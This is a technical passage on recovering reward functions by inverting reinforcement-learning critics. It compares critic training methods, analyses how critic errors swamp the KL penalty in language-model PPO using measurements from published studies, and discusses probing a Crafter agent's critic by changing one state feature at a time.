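On HalfCheetah, the method with the most accurate values recovered the least accurate rewards. On Humanoid, Monte Carlo training gave the most accurate values and rewards, because its value errors were small enough that the rewards stayed accurate even when those errors carried over in full. In all five tasks, the value error of Monte Carlo training was 0.7 to 1.5 times its reward error, while that of BRM was 38 to 77 times its reward error. Errors from Monte Carlo training therefore behave much like the independent errors of the previous section.

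These experiments weren't designed to recover rewards, and they used action-value critics. When the policy is deterministic, V(s) equals Q(s,π(s)), so the results on the policy's own data also apply to state values computed from the same networks. A network that takes only the state as input might make different errors. BRM's advantage would probably shrink in an environment with random transitions, where its loss also penalizes differences between the outputs at possible next states. Most actor-critic methods train their critics more like FQE or Monte Carlo, so the larger reward errors from those two methods are more relevant.

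### Smooth critics

In supervised learning, networks tend to fit the broad shape of a function before its fine detail. If critics learn in the same order, the errors left in a partly trained critic are mostly local, and the inversion usually doesn't reduce those.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, provide some evidence that critics miss local detail. They trained critics with PPO on FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so a cell's value is the probability of reaching the goal from that cell. With the same training settings, critics for larger grids were smoother and less accurate. This shows that detail is harder to learn in larger problems, but not that the networks learned the smooth part first.

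Inverting a smooth critic spreads rewards over the wrong states. Suppose the critic in the key-and-door example moves each value halfway towards the average of the three, 7.68, so that it outputs 5.87 at Start, 8.34 at Key and 8.84 at Door. The inversion then returns rewards of 2.11 at Start, 0.38 at Key and 8.84 at Door, when the true rewards are 0, 0 and 10.

### Language models with a known policy and known dynamics

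Language models avoid most of the problems with inputs other than the critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes the usual setup. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, and the model gives the probability of every action. The discount is 1, which causes no problem because every answer ends. The recovered rewards can then be wrong only if the critic is inaccurate or lags behind its policy.

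Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Choosing token a in state s then gives a reward of

−β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's choices, this is −β KL(s), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the answer ends, a grader or checking program adds a final score R. Since the value after the end is 0, an exact critic satisfies

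V(s) − Σ_a π(a|s) V(s+a) = −β KL(s) + π(end|s) R(s)

where s+a is the text with token a appended, and R(s) is the score the text would get if it ended at s. Wherever the text can't end yet, the inversion returns the KL penalty alone. Where it may end, the inversion adds the score multiplied by the probability of ending. This assumes that the penalty is part of the rewards used to train the critic. Some methods put it only in the policy's loss or omit it, and the recovered reward before the end should then be 0.

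The penalty per token is tiny compared with the values. Suppose β is 0.01, the divergence averages 0.02 per token and an answer has 1,000 tokens. The expected reward is then −0.0002 per token, or −0.2 for the whole answer, while the final score is 0 or 1. The effect of a critic's error depends on how the error varies from token to token.

| Illustrative critic error | Spurious reward per token | Compared with the penalty |
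|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too high before every token | 0 | none |
| Rises steadily by 0.05 over the answer | −0.00005 | a quarter |
| Independent errors of 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.0014 | 5 to 7 times |
| Independent errors of 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 250 to 350 times |

A constant error in the critic's values cancels completely at every step before the text can end, because the discount is 1. But tiny independent errors are enough to hide the penalty, and rounding alone could do so. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, which is 20 times the penalty.

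Computing the expected next value also requires care. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and an exact average needs the critic's output for each of them. We could leave out unlikely tokens, but if their probabilities add up to 0.0001 and values lie between 0 and 1, the error can reach 0.0001, half the penalty. Sampling is worse because, if the critic's output typically varies by 0.02 between possible next tokens, we need about 40,000 samples at one position to get the same accuracy.

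Someone with both models can compute the divergence directly, so the only unknown in the penalty is β. We can estimate it by fitting a line to the recovered reward as a function of the divergence at many positions. The slope is −β. Suppose the divergence varies by about 0.05 between positions. With 10,000 positions and independent value errors of 0.001, the estimate of β would be off by about 3%. With value errors of 0.05, it would be off by more than β itself, and we would need over a million positions to reduce the error to about 14%. The method works only if the critic's errors are unrelated to the divergence.

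### Measured errors of language-model critics

Published measurements suggest that the larger errors are more realistic. Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems and compared its critic's output at each state with the average score of 256 continuations sampled from that state. That average has a typical error of at most 0.03. The share of critic outputs within 0.05 of the average started low and rose to about 65% during training. Even an output within 0.05 can be off by 250 times the illustrative penalty.

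The critic was also poor at comparing neighbouring states. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point about as often as random guessing would. Its errors were larger at later steps in an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps vary more.

The same critics scored well on explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality:

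1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every outcome and 0 if it does no better than a constant. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured values between 0.7 and 0.9. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that it rose during training from 0.52 to 0.79 for the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model that uses tools, and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model. *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training.

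High explained variance doesn't imply accurate recovered rewards, because a critic can achieve it just by distinguishing hard prompts from easy ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that outputs the problem's solve rate, 0.9 or 0.1, at every step of an answer has an explained variance of 0.64, although its outputs contain no information about individual steps.

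Newer critics have similar weaknesses. Liang, Tang and colleagues (*Privy to the Foil*, 2026) also compared PPO critics with values sampled from 256 continuations per state. At the last position they tested, the mean squared error was about 0.15, a typical error of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. For the two kinds of steps that make up about 90% of the reasoning, changes in the critic's output from one step to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in the sampled values.

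Liang and colleagues improved the critic by showing it other answers to the same prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. This reduced the mean squared error at the last position to about 0.05 and raised the correlation for those steps to about 0.2. The other answers don't affect how the policy continues, so they help the critic without changing the true value. We could invert such a critic as usual, provided we keep the same reference answers in its input for every state.

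Li and colleagues found that the outputs of critics of a 4-billion-parameter model stay nearly flat within an answer while the sampled values change sharply. During training, the critic became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but its outputs varied less within each answer. More training therefore didn't add the missing detail, though it would have if networks simply learned the broad shape first and the detail later.

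They give two reasons for this flattening. First, when the only reward is the final score, every position in an answer has the same training target. The average loss over an answer then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

where v_t is the critic's output at position t, v̄ is its average over the answer and T is the number of positions. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, this wouldn't matter, because the true values still minimise the expected loss. But a critic sees most partial answers only once, so it can't average over many outcomes for each. The second reason is that neighbouring states share almost all their tokens. They produce similar updates, which make the critic's outputs more alike.

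To reduce the flattening, Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three positions in most answers and four in long ones. The error, measured after subtracting each answer's average, fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Training this way should help with differences between distant positions, but these results don't show that the critic is accurate from one token to the next.

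If there is no KL penalty, inverting a flat critic still gives the correct reward before the end of an answer. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and the critic outputs 0.5 throughout every answer. Before the end, the inversion returns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. At the end, it returns 0.5 for every answer, instead of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The flat critic causes no error before the end because the true value of each state equals the average value of the states that follow, so the variation the critic misses averages out. With a KL penalty, inverting a flat critic would miss the penalty too. A recovered reward of 0 before the end could therefore mean that training had no penalty or that the critic failed to learn it.

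*TPPO* (2026) compares the critic with sampled continuations at several points along an answer and checks whether both change in the same direction. This matters for the inversion because the critic's change between two points minus the true change is the change in value error. With a discount of 1, this equals the negative of the sum of the spurious rewards from the sampled tokens between those points. The near-zero correlations Liang and colleagues report thus suggest that, on individual answers, summing over a reasoning step doesn't remove much of the error.

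Liang et al. and Li et al. both trained without a KL penalty, so the recovered reward should be 0 before the end. Inverting their critics would measure the spurious reward directly, without sampling continuations.

### Changing one feature of a state at a time

Another way to study a critic is to change one feature of its input and see how the output changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also receives 0.1 for each health point it gains and −0.1 for each one it loses.

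Naderi and colleagues tested a PPO critic trained for 10 billion steps with a discount of 0.99. For each test, they created several versions of a game state and predicted how the critic should rank them. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the critic's output should be highest when a diamond is in view and the agent has the pickaxe. The last column shows roughly how often a critic with randomly ordered outputs would pass.

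| Expected ranking | States or pairs tested | Success rate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late-game inventory lowers the value, both early and late in the game | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is highest of four combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is highest of four combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
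| Water adds most when health and water levels are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | about 25% |
| Food adds most when health and food levels are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | about 25% |

The inventory result makes sense because each achievement gives a reward only once. An agent with many tools has already earned most of its possible rewards.

The diamond test is weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. A critic that added 0.3 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe would always pass, without having learned that the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the diamond. Fuller inventories tend to lower the value, which makes this explanation less likely, but a better test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is in view. The water and food tests do make this kind of comparison. All the results come from one training run, and the diamond, iron and plant tests use only moments just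 before the agent succeeded.

Unlike the inversion, this kind of probing shows which features affect the critic's output. It requires no policy, discount factor or model of the dynamics. It can also expose mistakes in the critic, because it compares the critic's rankings with those expected from the rules of the game. The inversion can't reveal such mistakes, since it turns any set of values into rewards consistent with them.

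But probing doesn't separate rewards from values. In the key-and-door example, giving the agent a key at Start would raise the value from 4.05 to 9, although the expected reward is 0 with or without the key. Making a plant ripe raised the Crafter critic's output by 0.65 on average, while eating a ripe plant for the first time gives a reward of 1. As Naderi and colleagues note, an unripe plant already has some value because it may ripen later.

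In 69% of 10,000 test runs, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, and the critic's output just before that step was negative 72% of the time. Entering lava carries no penalty, so it would be wrong to infer one from these negative outputs. Naderi and colleagues explain the behaviour by the health rewards. Losing a health point gives a reward of −0.1 immediately, while regaining it gives +0.1 only later, after discounting. Once few achievements remain, ending the game can therefore be better than continuing.

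The inversion could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the policy enters the lava with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches a state with a value of −0.2. The correct value before the step is 0.99 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.099, and subtracting the discounted expected next value gives a reward of 0. If the policy were certain to enter the lava, the correct value would be 0, and a negative output from the critic would be an error. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and more often collected diamonds and ate plants.

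Crafter would suit a direct test of the inversion, because its reward rule is public and a simulator can generate the possible next states. The main obstacle is that the critic's input contains only part of the state. For example, eating a cow earns a reward only the first time, but leaves no item in the inventory. The input to a critic without memory doesn't always show whether the agent has already earned that reward, so the inversion could at best return an average over both cases.
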